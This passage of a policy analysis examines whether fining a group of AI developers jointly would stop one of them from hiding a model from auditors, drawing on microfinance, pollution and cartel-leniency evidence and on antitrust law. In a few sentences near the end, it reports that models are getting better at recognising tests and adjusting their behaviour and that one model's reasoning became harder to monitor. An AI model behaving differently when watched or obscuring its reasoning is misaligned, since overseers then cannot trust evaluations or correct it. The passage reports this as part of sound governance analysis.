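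Joint liability may still have changed how the Mongolian women used their money. Group loans increased the number who ran businesses and the amount their households spent on food, whereas individual loans had no significant effect on poverty. Group borrowers also gave less to family and friends, while individual borrowers gave more. Attanasio and colleagues think joint liability may have discouraged women from using loans for things other than investment. A lender can't easily see how a borrower spends a loan, so this is modest evidence that peers can influence conduct an authority would miss.

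Only the Indian study found better repayment under group liability. *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (Carpena, Cole and colleagues, 2013) followed borrowers at one lender before and after it switched from individual to group loans. An earlier version of the paper names the lender as Saath and dates the switch to 2007. The same borrower was 11% less likely to miss a monthly instalment under group liability, and 20% less likely to miss a compulsory savings deposit.

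Saath did not choose at random who would switch. It also changed the interest rate, the size of the instalments and the way borrowers paid, and Giné and Karlan warn that the combination may explain the improvement. A loan from a neighbour can also keep a borrower from missing an instalment, so some of the 11% may reflect help from peers, which has no counterpart in an audit.

The Philippine trials cast doubt on how much of group lending's success came from joint liability. Women who already met and paid in public every week repaid about as well without it. This does not prove that the meetings kept repayment high, because Green Bank never stopped holding them. The Mongolian women with individual loans repaid without meetings, but they had pledged collateral.

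Giné and Karlan discuss two other studies in which peers mattered without legal liability. Feigenberg and colleagues found that borrowers who met weekly socialised more outside the meetings, and shared more risk, than those who met monthly. Breza studied borrowers in southern India after a mass default, when joint liability was no longer in force, and found that they were more likely to resume paying if the other members of their group were close to receiving a new loan.

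A regulator could cheaply copy the public part of these meetings by publishing each summons and whether the developer obeyed it. The embarrassment that makes a villager find a few dollars every week is unlikely to outweigh A's $3bn gain, although A's customers and investors would also read the list.

Joint liability can also spread default, as Besley and Coate predicted. In another Indian case that Giné and Karlan describe, a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa that made Muslims default on their microcredit loans. Borrowers with several loans tended to default on those from groups with more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more of other people's debts. In 80% of the credit groups, either all the loans were repaid or none were, compared with only 20% of neighbourhoods. If social pressure alone had spread the defaults, it should have affected neighbours as well as fellow borrowers,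 although a neighbourhood that contains several groups would be less uniform in any case. The episode is the best field evidence that one developer might refuse a summons to produce a model because another had already refused.

### Fining a group when only the total is visible

Laboratory studies of pollution deal with a regulator that cannot tell who is responsible, such as when several firms discharge waste into one river and the regulator can measure only the total. In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpizar Rodriguez, Requate and Schram (2004) had Costa Rican coffee mill managers and students play the polluters. One version fined everyone when total pollution was too high, and the other fined members at random. The expected payoff was the same in both.

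Fining everyone and fining one random suspect worked equally well, which fits Miceli and Segerson's result that the two can be equivalent. Players mostly behaved efficiently, but less often than theory predicted. Managers and students behaved differently, so results from games played by undergraduates may not apply to companies.

Fines did worse in a later comparison, *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy*. Neither kind of fine led players to the efficient outcome, and players with experience of similar games cut pollution even less. A combined tax and subsidy did better. Rozan (2016) lists a dozen laboratory studies that found group taxes on pollution efficient, but notes that critics object to the very large penalties these taxes can impose. Sarr (2021) describes an experiment in which players who could talk at no cost kept pollution close to the best level for society. Later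 work confirmed this as long as talking was not too expensive.

Rodriguez, Pfaff and Velez (2020) ran a game with 640 people from mining communities on Colombia's Pacific coast, in which groups had to reach a shared target. Collective rewards could bring a group into full compliance, and members sometimes contributed more than was worthwhile.

All these schemes depend on something the regulator can measure for the whole group, such as the water quality of a river. There is no obvious equivalent for hidden models. The best candidate may be a large gap between the total computing the five developers used and the amount their declared models account for.

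Even then, the pollution games would provide little evidence about peer pressure, because a player who polluted less made the fine less likely for itself as well as for the group. A large enough fine could therefore work without players influencing each other, whereas A's capped fine could not.

### Groups whose members can punish one another

Other experiments use a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared project. Each contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor more than they get back. Eric Dickson's unpublished paper *On the (In)effectiveness of Collective Punishment* (2007) used groups of five and gave one randomly chosen member the power to punish the others collectively. According to the summary in *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021), collective punishment raised contributions slightly and briefly when the punisher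 gained from higher contributions. It lowered them when the punisher's interests were opposed to the group's.

Dickson's punisher always detected low contributions, so the game is closer to a developer openly refusing to produce a model than to one hiding it. The difference between his two punishers is a reason not to let an AI regulator keep the fines it collects. Medieval lords and sheriffs who profited from the view of frankpledge had much the same conflict of interest.

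Chapkovski's own experiment compared individual and group fines more directly. He put 108 Columbia University students into groups of three for 15 rounds. In each round, a student received 20 tokens, worth five cents each, and chose how many to contribute to a group project. Each contributed token paid half a token to each of the three members.

A computer checked each group's contributions with a probability of one in three. If it found that a student had broken the rule by giving 10 tokens or fewer, only that student lost 7 tokens under individual fines, while all three members lost 7 each under group fines. In some groups, members could then punish one another, spending one token to take two from a partner. The students kept the same partners throughout but did not know who they were, which made it hard to take revenge in later rounds.

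The expected fine was too small to make obeying the rule worthwhile. Contributing the minimum of 11 tokens cost a student 5.5, while the expected fine for contributing nothing was about 2.3, or 42% of the gain from breaking the rule. That is almost the same proportion as A's $1.2bn fine to its $3bn gain.

| | Individual fine | Group fine |
|---|---|---|
| Members could not punish one another | 8.2 tokens, 47% broke the rule | 8.1 tokens, 51% broke the rule |
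| Members could punish one another | 11.4 tokens, 31% broke the rule | 10.0 tokens, 36% broke the rule |

Members contributed more when they could punish one another, but adding a group fine did not increase contributions. Chapkovski reports that the fine significantly reduced contributions among students who could punish their partners. That conclusion is probably too strong, because those 57 students played in only 19 groups and group members affect one another's choices. In his simplest regression that allows for repeated decisions by the same person, the estimated overall effect of group fines is −0.7 tokens, with a standard error of 1.2, which is consistent with anything from a loss of 3 tokens to a gain of 1.6.

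Two students could together take up to 40 tokens from a partner who broke the rule, about seven times what he saved by not contributing. B, C, D and E would have far less power over A, so it is discouraging that even these students did no better under a group fine. But the computer already identified rule-breakers and punished them at no cost, so the experiment could not test whether a group fine would lead peers to reveal what only they knew.

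Most of the students thought group fines were unfair, and those who thought their rule was fairer contributed more. A student who resents a fine can only contribute less in the next round, but a developer can take the regulator to court.

*Collective sanctions*, the same researcher's doctoral thesis (Chapkovskii, 2018), found no support for collective sanctions in any of three settings. Chapkovski also describes a bribery game in which the threat of collective sanctions did not stop officials from taking bribes. The main exception he cites is a 2010 experiment by Fatas, Morales and Ubeda, in which one random member of a team that contributed too little lost his share of the proceeds. Cooperation rose substantially. The risk of exclusion in that game grew with the number of people who broke the rule, which could make obeying it the better choice for each player, whereas a capped fine on A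 and its peers would not give A that incentive.

### Cheating that nobody can trace

Newer experiments show a clearer benefit from collective punishment when nobody can identify the cheats. In the Mind Game, a participant privately writes down a number, sees a random number on a screen and reports whether the two match, earning money for a "yes". Nobody can catch an individual liar, but researchers can estimate how much a large group lied because they know how often the numbers should match by chance.

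In *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*, Schild reports that collective punishment reduced dishonesty by about 40% compared with control conditions across four preregistered experiments. The research in *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment* included these experiments and two surveys on who supports such punishment, with a total of 11,020 participants in three countries. Schild considers the reduction similar in size to the effect of individual punishment, but the figure for individual punishment comes from other people's studies, so the comparison does not show how the two rules would affect the same people in the same game.

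The threat of losing money may not explain the whole effect. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues divided 1,556 online participants among three versions of the game. The first had no punishment. The second cut everyone's earnings if lying in the group passed a threshold, but by less than a liar gained. In the third, participants faced no punishment but saw a message giving the same threshold as the highest acceptable level of dishonesty. Collective punishment reduced lying, but the message alone reduced it more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a financial penalty can encourage people to calculate instead of following the norm.

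The Mind Game is a better parallel to hidden models than the loan trials are, because its participants can lie in secret. But a participant who lies for a small payment may stop when reminded that others disapprove, whereas A's lawyers and executives already know what a summons demands and have $3bn at stake. The method of detection would also fail with five developers, because it compares the answers of a large group with the rate expected if everyone were honest. An honest industry would have no undisclosed models, but the regulator cannot count the actual number to make the comparison.

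### An experiment on audit evasion

In randomised loan trials, group liability had close to no effect on failures that an authority can see. The only favourable study found 11% fewer missed instalments, but several loan terms had changed at once. For cheating that cannot be traced, collective punishment works about 40% better than no punishment, but the studies have not compared it with an individual penalty of the same total size. Psychologists have paid more attention to why people punish groups and how they judge such punishment. *Understanding collective punishment* reviews 47 studies from 24 articles on these questions.

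None of these studies asks whether a company would give an inspector the right AI model. A laboratory version could turn each billion dollars in the example into one dollar. In each group of five, player A would gain $3 by keeping a file from an inspector. Different groups would play under one of four rules:

- A alone pays $1.20 for withholding the file.
- Every member pays $1.20, for a total of $6.
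- A alone pays $6.
- A alone pays $1.20, and everyone reads a statement that members should produce their files.

Comparing the two $6 rules would show whether peers add anything beyond the effect of a larger individual fine. The statement would help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of announcing a norm. Players would need to start with at least $6 each to be able to pay the larger fine.

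In half the groups, the inspector would know that A had refused. In the other half, the inspector would have a one in ten chance of finding the hidden file, and some of the other players would receive a private clue that it existed. Those players could report the clue, stay silent, or spend money to reduce A's earnings. The main result would be how often the inspector received the right file, because players could report and punish often without the inspector ever receiving it.

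Such an experiment would have to be large. If 40% of the A players withheld the file under one rule and 30% under another, researchers would need about 350 groups (1,750 people) per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all four rules, each with open and hidden refusals, would take 14,000 people.

A country with five large developers could form only one liability group from them, so it could never run this test on the firms that matter most. A regulator could instead assign joint liability at random among some 3,500 smaller businesses that use AI systems and ask each to produce a system for inspection. These businesses would have lawyers to consult and trade secrets to protect, but few would gain anything close to $3bn by hiding a model.

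## What changes when the members are competitors

AI developers compete for the same chips, researchers and customers, so a developer may care about its rivals' losses as well as its own. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests that the first firm to sell a highly capable model could win a disproportionate share of the market and easier access to capital. In such a race, a developer may mind a fine less if its rivals have to pay it too.

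A simple way to represent this is to suppose that each firm tries to maximise

own profit − w × average profit of its rivals

where w is the weight it puts on their profits. A firm with w = 0 cares only about its own money. A firm with w = 1 would give up a dollar to make its average rival a dollar poorer. The calculations below use w = 0.5, which is an illustration and not an estimate.

### How rivalry weakens the fine on A

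If the regulator fines A alone, the fine costs A the full $1.2bn. If each rival must also pay $1.2bn, A values their loss at half that amount, so the fine's net cost to A is only $0.6bn. At w = 1, A would value their loss at the full $1.2bn, and the net cost would be zero.

| Kind of fine | A pays | Each peer pays | Cost to A at w = 0.5 | Extra loss needed to make A comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
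| Individual | $1.2bn | nothing | $1.2bn | $1.8bn |
| $1.2bn divided equally | $0.24bn | $0.24bn | $0.12bn | $2.88bn |
| $1.2bn charged in full to each | $1.2bn | $1.2bn | $0.6bn | $2.4bn |
| Residual, $3bn in total | $1.2bn | $0.45bn | $0.975bn | $2.025bn |

When the members are competitors, charging every member in full makes A more willing to refuse than an individual fine would, whereas without rivalry it left A's own incentive unchanged. The peers need an extra $600m of leverage over A just to offset this effect.

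This depends on A competing mainly with the other members. If A also had four equally important foreign rivals outside the group, its average rival would lose only $0.6bn, and the group fine would cost A $0.9bn. The effect would disappear if A cared only about absolute profit, as a developer with loyal customers and easy credit might. It would reverse if the same investment funds owned large stakes in all five developers and A's managers acted in those funds' interests, because w would then be negative. At w = −0.5, the group fine would cost A $1.8bn.

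### A small member that defaults on purpose

A sixth member, F, now joins with a turnover of $2bn. F has nothing to hide and would gain nothing directly by keeping its model from the auditor. If it refuses anyway, it pays 3% of its turnover, or $60m, while A to E pay $1.2bn each. At w = 0.5, F values its rivals' loss at $600m and comes out $540m ahead. F would gain from defaulting at any w above 0.05.

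Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs even if none of them leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs tend to sell less. The firm can then raise its prices or take their customers. A firm using this strategy does not have to lose money for years first, unlike one that tries to ruin its rivals by undercutting them.

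A single fine is a weak version of this strategy. It does not raise A's cost of serving another customer, so A has no obvious reason to raise its prices after paying. F benefits only if the loss makes its rivals cut back, perhaps by ordering fewer chips or postponing a training run. Repeated defaults would be closer to what Salop and Scheffman had in mind. If the large developers expected F to default once every three years, each would expect to lose 1% of its turnover a year, much like a tax on its sales.

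Because fines are scaled to turnover, F can impose $6bn of fines on its rivals by paying $60m itself. Legislators have a good reason to scale them, since a flat fine of $1.2bn would take 60% of F's turnover. Scaling is also harmless if F measures its position in percentages, because every member loses the same 3% of turnover. But F gains when absolute sums matter, as they do when developers bid against each other for chips.

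One solution is to limit each peer's payment to the amount the evader pays. A to E would then owe $60m each if F defaulted. F would value their combined loss at only $30m, less than the $60m it would pay itself, so defaulting would leave it worse off. However, the large members would have less reason to make sure F complied. Residual liability, under which the peers owe only the part of the penalty above F's cap, is not enough by itself. If the total penalty were $1.2bn, the other five would owe $228m each, and F would still come out $54m ahead.

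The regulator could also threaten to exclude F from the market, which would work if staying in it was worth more than $540m to F. A fairer-sounding rule would excuse the peers whenever an evader defaulted on purpose to hurt them, but it would require proof of motive, and F could easily present sabotage as an engineering delay.

### Reporting a rival, truthfully or not

Rivalry also gives B to E a reason to want A audited when the law fines only A. An audited developer has to prepare for the inspectors and may have to delay or restrict a product, and it can lose business to a competitor that avoids an audit. If A openly refuses and pays its own fine, it ends up $1.8bn richer. This raises the average profit of B's rivals by $450m, which B counts as a $225m loss at w = 0.5. With a full group fine, B's loss from A's refusal rises to $975m. The group fine therefore adds $750m to B's incentive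 to make A comply. It would add $1.2bn if B did not care about its rivals' profits.

Suppose instead that A hides the model and B finds out. If B reports it, A loses its $3bn gain and pays the $1.2bn fine. The table assumes that nobody else would have discovered the model.

| Who pays the fine | B's gain from reporting A |
|---|---|
| A alone | $525m |
| Every member, in full | −$225m |
| Every member except the one that reported A | $975m |

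A group fine with no exception for informers would thus make a rival that wanted to expose A prefer to stay silent. This is a serious objection, because finding hidden models was the best reason to involve the peers.

Exempting the informer solves that problem but makes false accusations more tempting. Suppose B fabricates evidence of a hidden model at A, with a one in twenty chance that the regulator believes it and wrongly fines everyone except B. B's expected gain from the lie is $30m, compared with $7.5m if the regulator could fine only A. B might gain something even if the regulator didn't believe the evidence, because A's engineers would have to spend weeks answering questions.

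Medieval justices penalised the people of Ling for naming the wrong killer, and an AI regulator would likewise need a penalty for false reports. It should apply only to a developer that knew its report was false. Honest suspicions about a competitor's secret work will often be mistaken, and a developer would not report its suspicions if it were penalised for every mistake. The regulator should also check a report before suspending or fining anyone.

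### Keeping newcomers out

If developers must belong to a group to do business, existing members can use admission and expulsion to protect themselves from competition. Medieval London made newcomers find two guarantors, but the guarantors did not have to be their competitors.

The commercial motive for expelling a member could easily exceed the safety motive. Suppose E makes $2.4bn of profit a year in this market and has a 10% chance of failing to produce a model in a given year. With a full group fine, E's membership costs each of the other four an expected $120m a year. If they expelled E and divided its profits equally, each would gain $600m a year. They could cite E's unreliability whichever motive decided the vote, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which one had.

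A newcomer is even easier to reject, because it has no record of answering summonses and the members can call it an unknown risk. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies in the United States, raised a similar concern in September 2026. He said that AI companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and was not discussing group fines, but a compulsory group whose members chose one another would be a clear example of such a barrier. The regulator should therefore decide who joins and who leaves, though this would remove the peers' strongest means of pressuring A.

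### What American competition law allows

To make A comply, B to E would want to know which models A was training, where, and when it planned to release them. They might then agree to stop renting computers to A. Both steps can raise concerns under competition law, because firms that know one another's plans have less need to compete, and firms that act together can deprive a rival of what it needs to operate.

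In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

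Expelling a member can violate antitrust law. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a shop as automatically illegal, but it left that treatment open for groups that have market power or control something firms need in order to compete. A group that every AI developer had to belong to would probably meet that description.

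Friedman is more optimistic about cooperation on safety. He expects jointly liable developers to share safety tools, negotiate safety practices and agree to outside audits. He thinks genuine cooperation of this sort would plausibly survive the rule of reason, and that a statute could remove any doubt by adding an explicit exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

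Felstead gives several reasons for doubt, though he is writing about an agreement to pause AI development, which is riskier than sharing tools. A court might treat a pause as a limit on output and not apply the rule of reason. Even if it did apply the rule, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for defecting, would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. An agreement by B to E to watch and discipline A would help a plaintiff in the same way.

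Friedman is probably right about shared tools and outside audits. His argument is much weaker for a joint refusal to deal, the kind of cooperation that would put real pressure on A. A successful plaintiff in an American antitrust case can recover three times its losses. Suppose B to E boycotted A and cost it $1.8bn, the extra loss needed to make A comply if it cares only about its own profit. If a court later found the boycott unlawful, the four would owe A $5.4bn, more than the $4.8bn in fines they had hoped to avoid.

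Developers would face less legal risk if each contracted separately with the same auditor. Felstead considers a pause arranged in a similar way more defensible than a direct agreement to pause, but he warns that it could still work like a direct agreement if one firm's failed test limited another firm's output. When A is summoned, the auditor could keep A's technical information confidential and tell B, C, D and E only whether A had produced its model. Each could then decide independently whether to keep doing business with A, but the peers would have less combined leverage.

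### Guidance and proposed exemptions in the United States

Developers have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them. The FTC asked for comments by 24 April on topics including information sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors", both of which a frankpledge group would need. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) describes the agencies as still working on the update in July.

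Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August, gives an example of how this uncertainty affects developers. Several of the largest belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety information. Its director testified that members had been very cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. They had not discussed how to stop it. Antitrust may not be the only obstacle, because the article was written by people who helped develop a bill on the subject, and an industry body has its own reasons to ask for legal protection. But if developers hesitate to discuss a threat to all of them, they are unlikely to investigate a fellow member without clear permission.

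Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law. Developers could exchange information or assistance about listed security risks, such as AI systems helping people build biological weapons. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI systems to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

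The Senate bill would fit a frankpledge group poorly. The risks it lists include an AI system that substantially reduces an auditor's ability to evaluate or control it, but it is unclear whether this covers a developer keeping a model from the auditor when the model is harmless in itself. The bill's information-sharing exemption does not permit boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information, and a similar proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) has the same restriction. The Senate bill does not repeat the restriction for agreements to delay or limit AI, so the peers might argue that cutting off A's computers was a lawful way to limit its training.

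A developer that claims either exemption must also prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served any other aim. Under a group fine, B would be acting at least partly to avoid paying $1.2bn. The penalty meant to make B discipline A could therefore make B lose its legal protection.

Political support for an antitrust exemption looks uncertain. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for one that would let rivals coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson responded with suspicion, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration was equally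 hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

On 16 September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies had been in contact for several weeks. Within a week, and before Congress had acted, private plaintiffs filed an antitrust suit over subscribers' interests. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which remains only an allegation. Guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department would not have prevented the suit, because such guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments.

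Antitrust specialists are mostly wary of an exemption too. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a panel's views on whether developers should have special protection when they coordinate for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Some suggested that developers ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months, so the deadline in A's summons could pass first.

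### When the law orders firms to act together

A statute could avoid much of the problem by specifying exactly what the peers must do. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop work when a model crossed a set threshold, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. Similarly, a law could require every cloud provider to suspend service to A on the regulator's instruction.

If the law only fines B to E when A refuses to produce its model for audit, it leaves them to choose how to prevent the refusal, so they would have trouble claiming that the law had forced them into a boycott. But if the regulator decides when to cut off A's computers, the peers are only carrying out its orders, and fining them for A's refusal adds little.

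The EU's rules lead to a similar result. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (not Article 101 of the AI Act) prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Firms can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover research, technical standards, information exchange and environmental sustainability, but have no chapter on AI safety. They treat exchanges of future plans as especially risky, and a developer's training schedule could easily count as such a plan.

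In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the competition rules cover only what firms do on their own initiative. A firm has a defence if national law requires its conduct or leaves no room for competition, but not if the law merely encourages that conduct. A group fine that doesn't specify what members must do would probably count as encouragement, however strong. B could therefore face a $1.2bn fine if it failed to restrain A, and a competition fine of up to $4bn if it joined an unlawful boycott to restrain A.

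## What changes when members cannot see one another's models

When A openly refuses to produce its model, everyone knows. The other members, B, C, D and E, need leverage over A, and more information about its models would not give them any. If A instead leaves a model off its list or gives inspectors the wrong version, the other members have to discover the failure before they can act, and at first they know little more than the regulator does.

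They would have to discover a great deal to change A's decision. Suppose discovery comes early enough to cost A its whole $3bn gain as well as the $1.2bn fine. If p is the chance of discovery, hiding the model pays when

(1 − p) × $3bn > p × $1.2bn

so A stops hiding it only when p is above 71%. The regulator alone has a 10% chance. If each of the four peers also had a one in four chance of finding the model, independently of the others, and always reported what it found, the combined chance would be 71.5%, which is barely enough. In practice the four would hear many of the same rumours, so their chances would not be independent.

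### What one developer can learn about another

Anyone can buy access to a released model, and a rival's engineers can learn a lot by testing it. They can measure its abilities, find requests that it wrongly accepts or refuses, and often notice when its owner has changed it. A regulator could use similar tests to check for a substitution, by putting the same thousand questions to A's public product and to the model A supplied for inspection. A large difference in the answers would suggest two different versions. But the regulator can do this without B's help, and nobody can do it for a model that has never had a public version.

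Developers also publish system cards, reports on a model's tests and safeguards. Martino Lena describes two admissions in the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted it as capable of the task. The company also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Rivals can learn something from such details, but developers decide much of what is relevant enough to disclose, and they write system cards only for models they choose to announce.

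An engineer who leaves member A for member B might know things about A that B cannot see, such as that A trained a second model, what A called it and where it runs. Her confidentiality agreement and trade secret law would generally forbid her to tell B. In the United States, however, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. She could therefore report the model to the regulator, and fining B would not help her do so.

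Cloud providers see a developer's work differently from its fellow members, because they know how many chips it rents and for how long. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that several leading developers work closely with a few providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would occupy 20,000 chips for nearly five months if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The provider would notice that, but it might not know whether the customer was training only a declared model or an undeclared one as well. Retraining a declared model to make a hidden version might need a hundredth of the computing, and the provider would be unable to distinguish it from ordinary work. If A owned its data centres, no supplier would have even the rental information.

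### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can learn more if they agree to test one another. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API.

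In the exercise's tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards.

The tests covered only publicly available models, according to VentureBeat, so an undeclared model would have been left out. VentureBeat also reported that Anthropic excluded o3-pro because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools best supported. OpenAI acknowledged that differences in access and familiarity made exact comparisons difficult. It had already launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results on 27 August, so the report described models that were no longer its newest.

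The companies also depended on each other's goodwill. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that August. Anthropic alleged that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Under a frankpledge rule, A could also cut off B's access just as B became suspicious, and might have a legitimate commercial reason to do so.

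OpenAI hoped the exercise would set an example for the industry, but later plans have relied more on outsiders than on rival developers. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

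### What developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum runs the closest thing the industry has to a system of mutual warning. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. By May 2026, the participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

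A member that warns the others about a dangerous new ability may incidentally reveal that it has a new model. But the agreement does not call for members to list their models, and it restricts what they can do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, which include improving safeguards, planning for incidents and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems, but not checking whether another member has obeyed a summons.

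The forum also warns that sharing information quickly loses its value when participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. The forum has an interest in saying this, because its members would bear any new duties, but the concern is reasonable for a group fine. If B had to pay for A's hidden models, B would search everything A told it for clues, and A would tell it less. The fine might give the regulator a few leads about hidden models but leave developers with fewer warnings about jailbreaks.

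Better access would not remove every difficulty, even for official British testers, who see some models before release. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Seven months earlier, the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* had concluded that existing methods largely worked for current systems, though models were getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour.

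The institute studied an AI system's behavior, not the company conduct that a regulator would investigate when looking for a hidden model. Its findings matter for peer monitoring, though, because B might test A's public model, find nothing wrong and still have little evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

### The reason to stay silent

Suppose B does learn that A has a hidden model. Under the law, every member owes the full $1.2bn, even one that reports the model. If B stays silent, the regulator has a 10% chance of finding the model, so B's expected fine is $120m. If B reports it, B is certain to pay $1.2bn, which is $1.08bn more than its expected fine for staying silent.

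Improving the regulator's own detection would not make B speak. Even if the regulator had a 90% chance of finding the model, B would expect to pay $1.08bn by staying silent, less than the $1.2bn it would pay by speaking.

B would be better off not investigating A. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of damages can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. A group fine without an exception would similarly discourage B from investigating A, and a penalty for concealment, like those that medieval courts imposed on villages, would make knowing even riskier for B.

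### Excusing the member that reports

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess escapes the penalty. In 1993 the US Justice Department made this immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation began, if it met certain conditions.

Nobody can count hidden cartels, so the economist Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked at how the number of discoveries changed over twenty years of American cases. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump after its introduction. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should then fall below their old level. Miller found both changes. He estimated with a model that the detection rate rose by 62% and the rate at which cartels formed fell by 59%. These estimates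 depend on the model, because a later fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better.

European evidence is weaker. *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (Brenner, 2009) found that the programme the EU introduced in 1996 shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no clear sign that it deterred cartels. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), a laboratory experiment, found that leniency reduced the number of cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when players could earn a reward for reporting.

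With full immunity, reporting A's hidden model costs B nothing, while silence still costs it an expected $120m. A partial discount would have to exceed 90% of B's fine to make reporting cheaper than silence. The EU offers 30–50% to the second firm to help in a cartel case, which would leave B owing at least $600m.

Immunity gives members a stronger reason to report when they fear that another member will report first. If B thinks there is an even chance that C will report A first, silence costs B an expected $660m. This fear drives many confessions in cartel cases, but cartel members have taken part in the offence and hold the emails that prove it, whereas B may have only heard a rumour at a conference. A's own employees are the ones who know as much about its offence as a cartel member knows about the cartel's.

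Rewarding them might therefore do more than giving B immunity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays qualifying whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1m. At the lowest rate, an engineer who exposed A's hidden model would receive $120m from A's fine, as much as immunity would save B. She would also have much better evidence than B.

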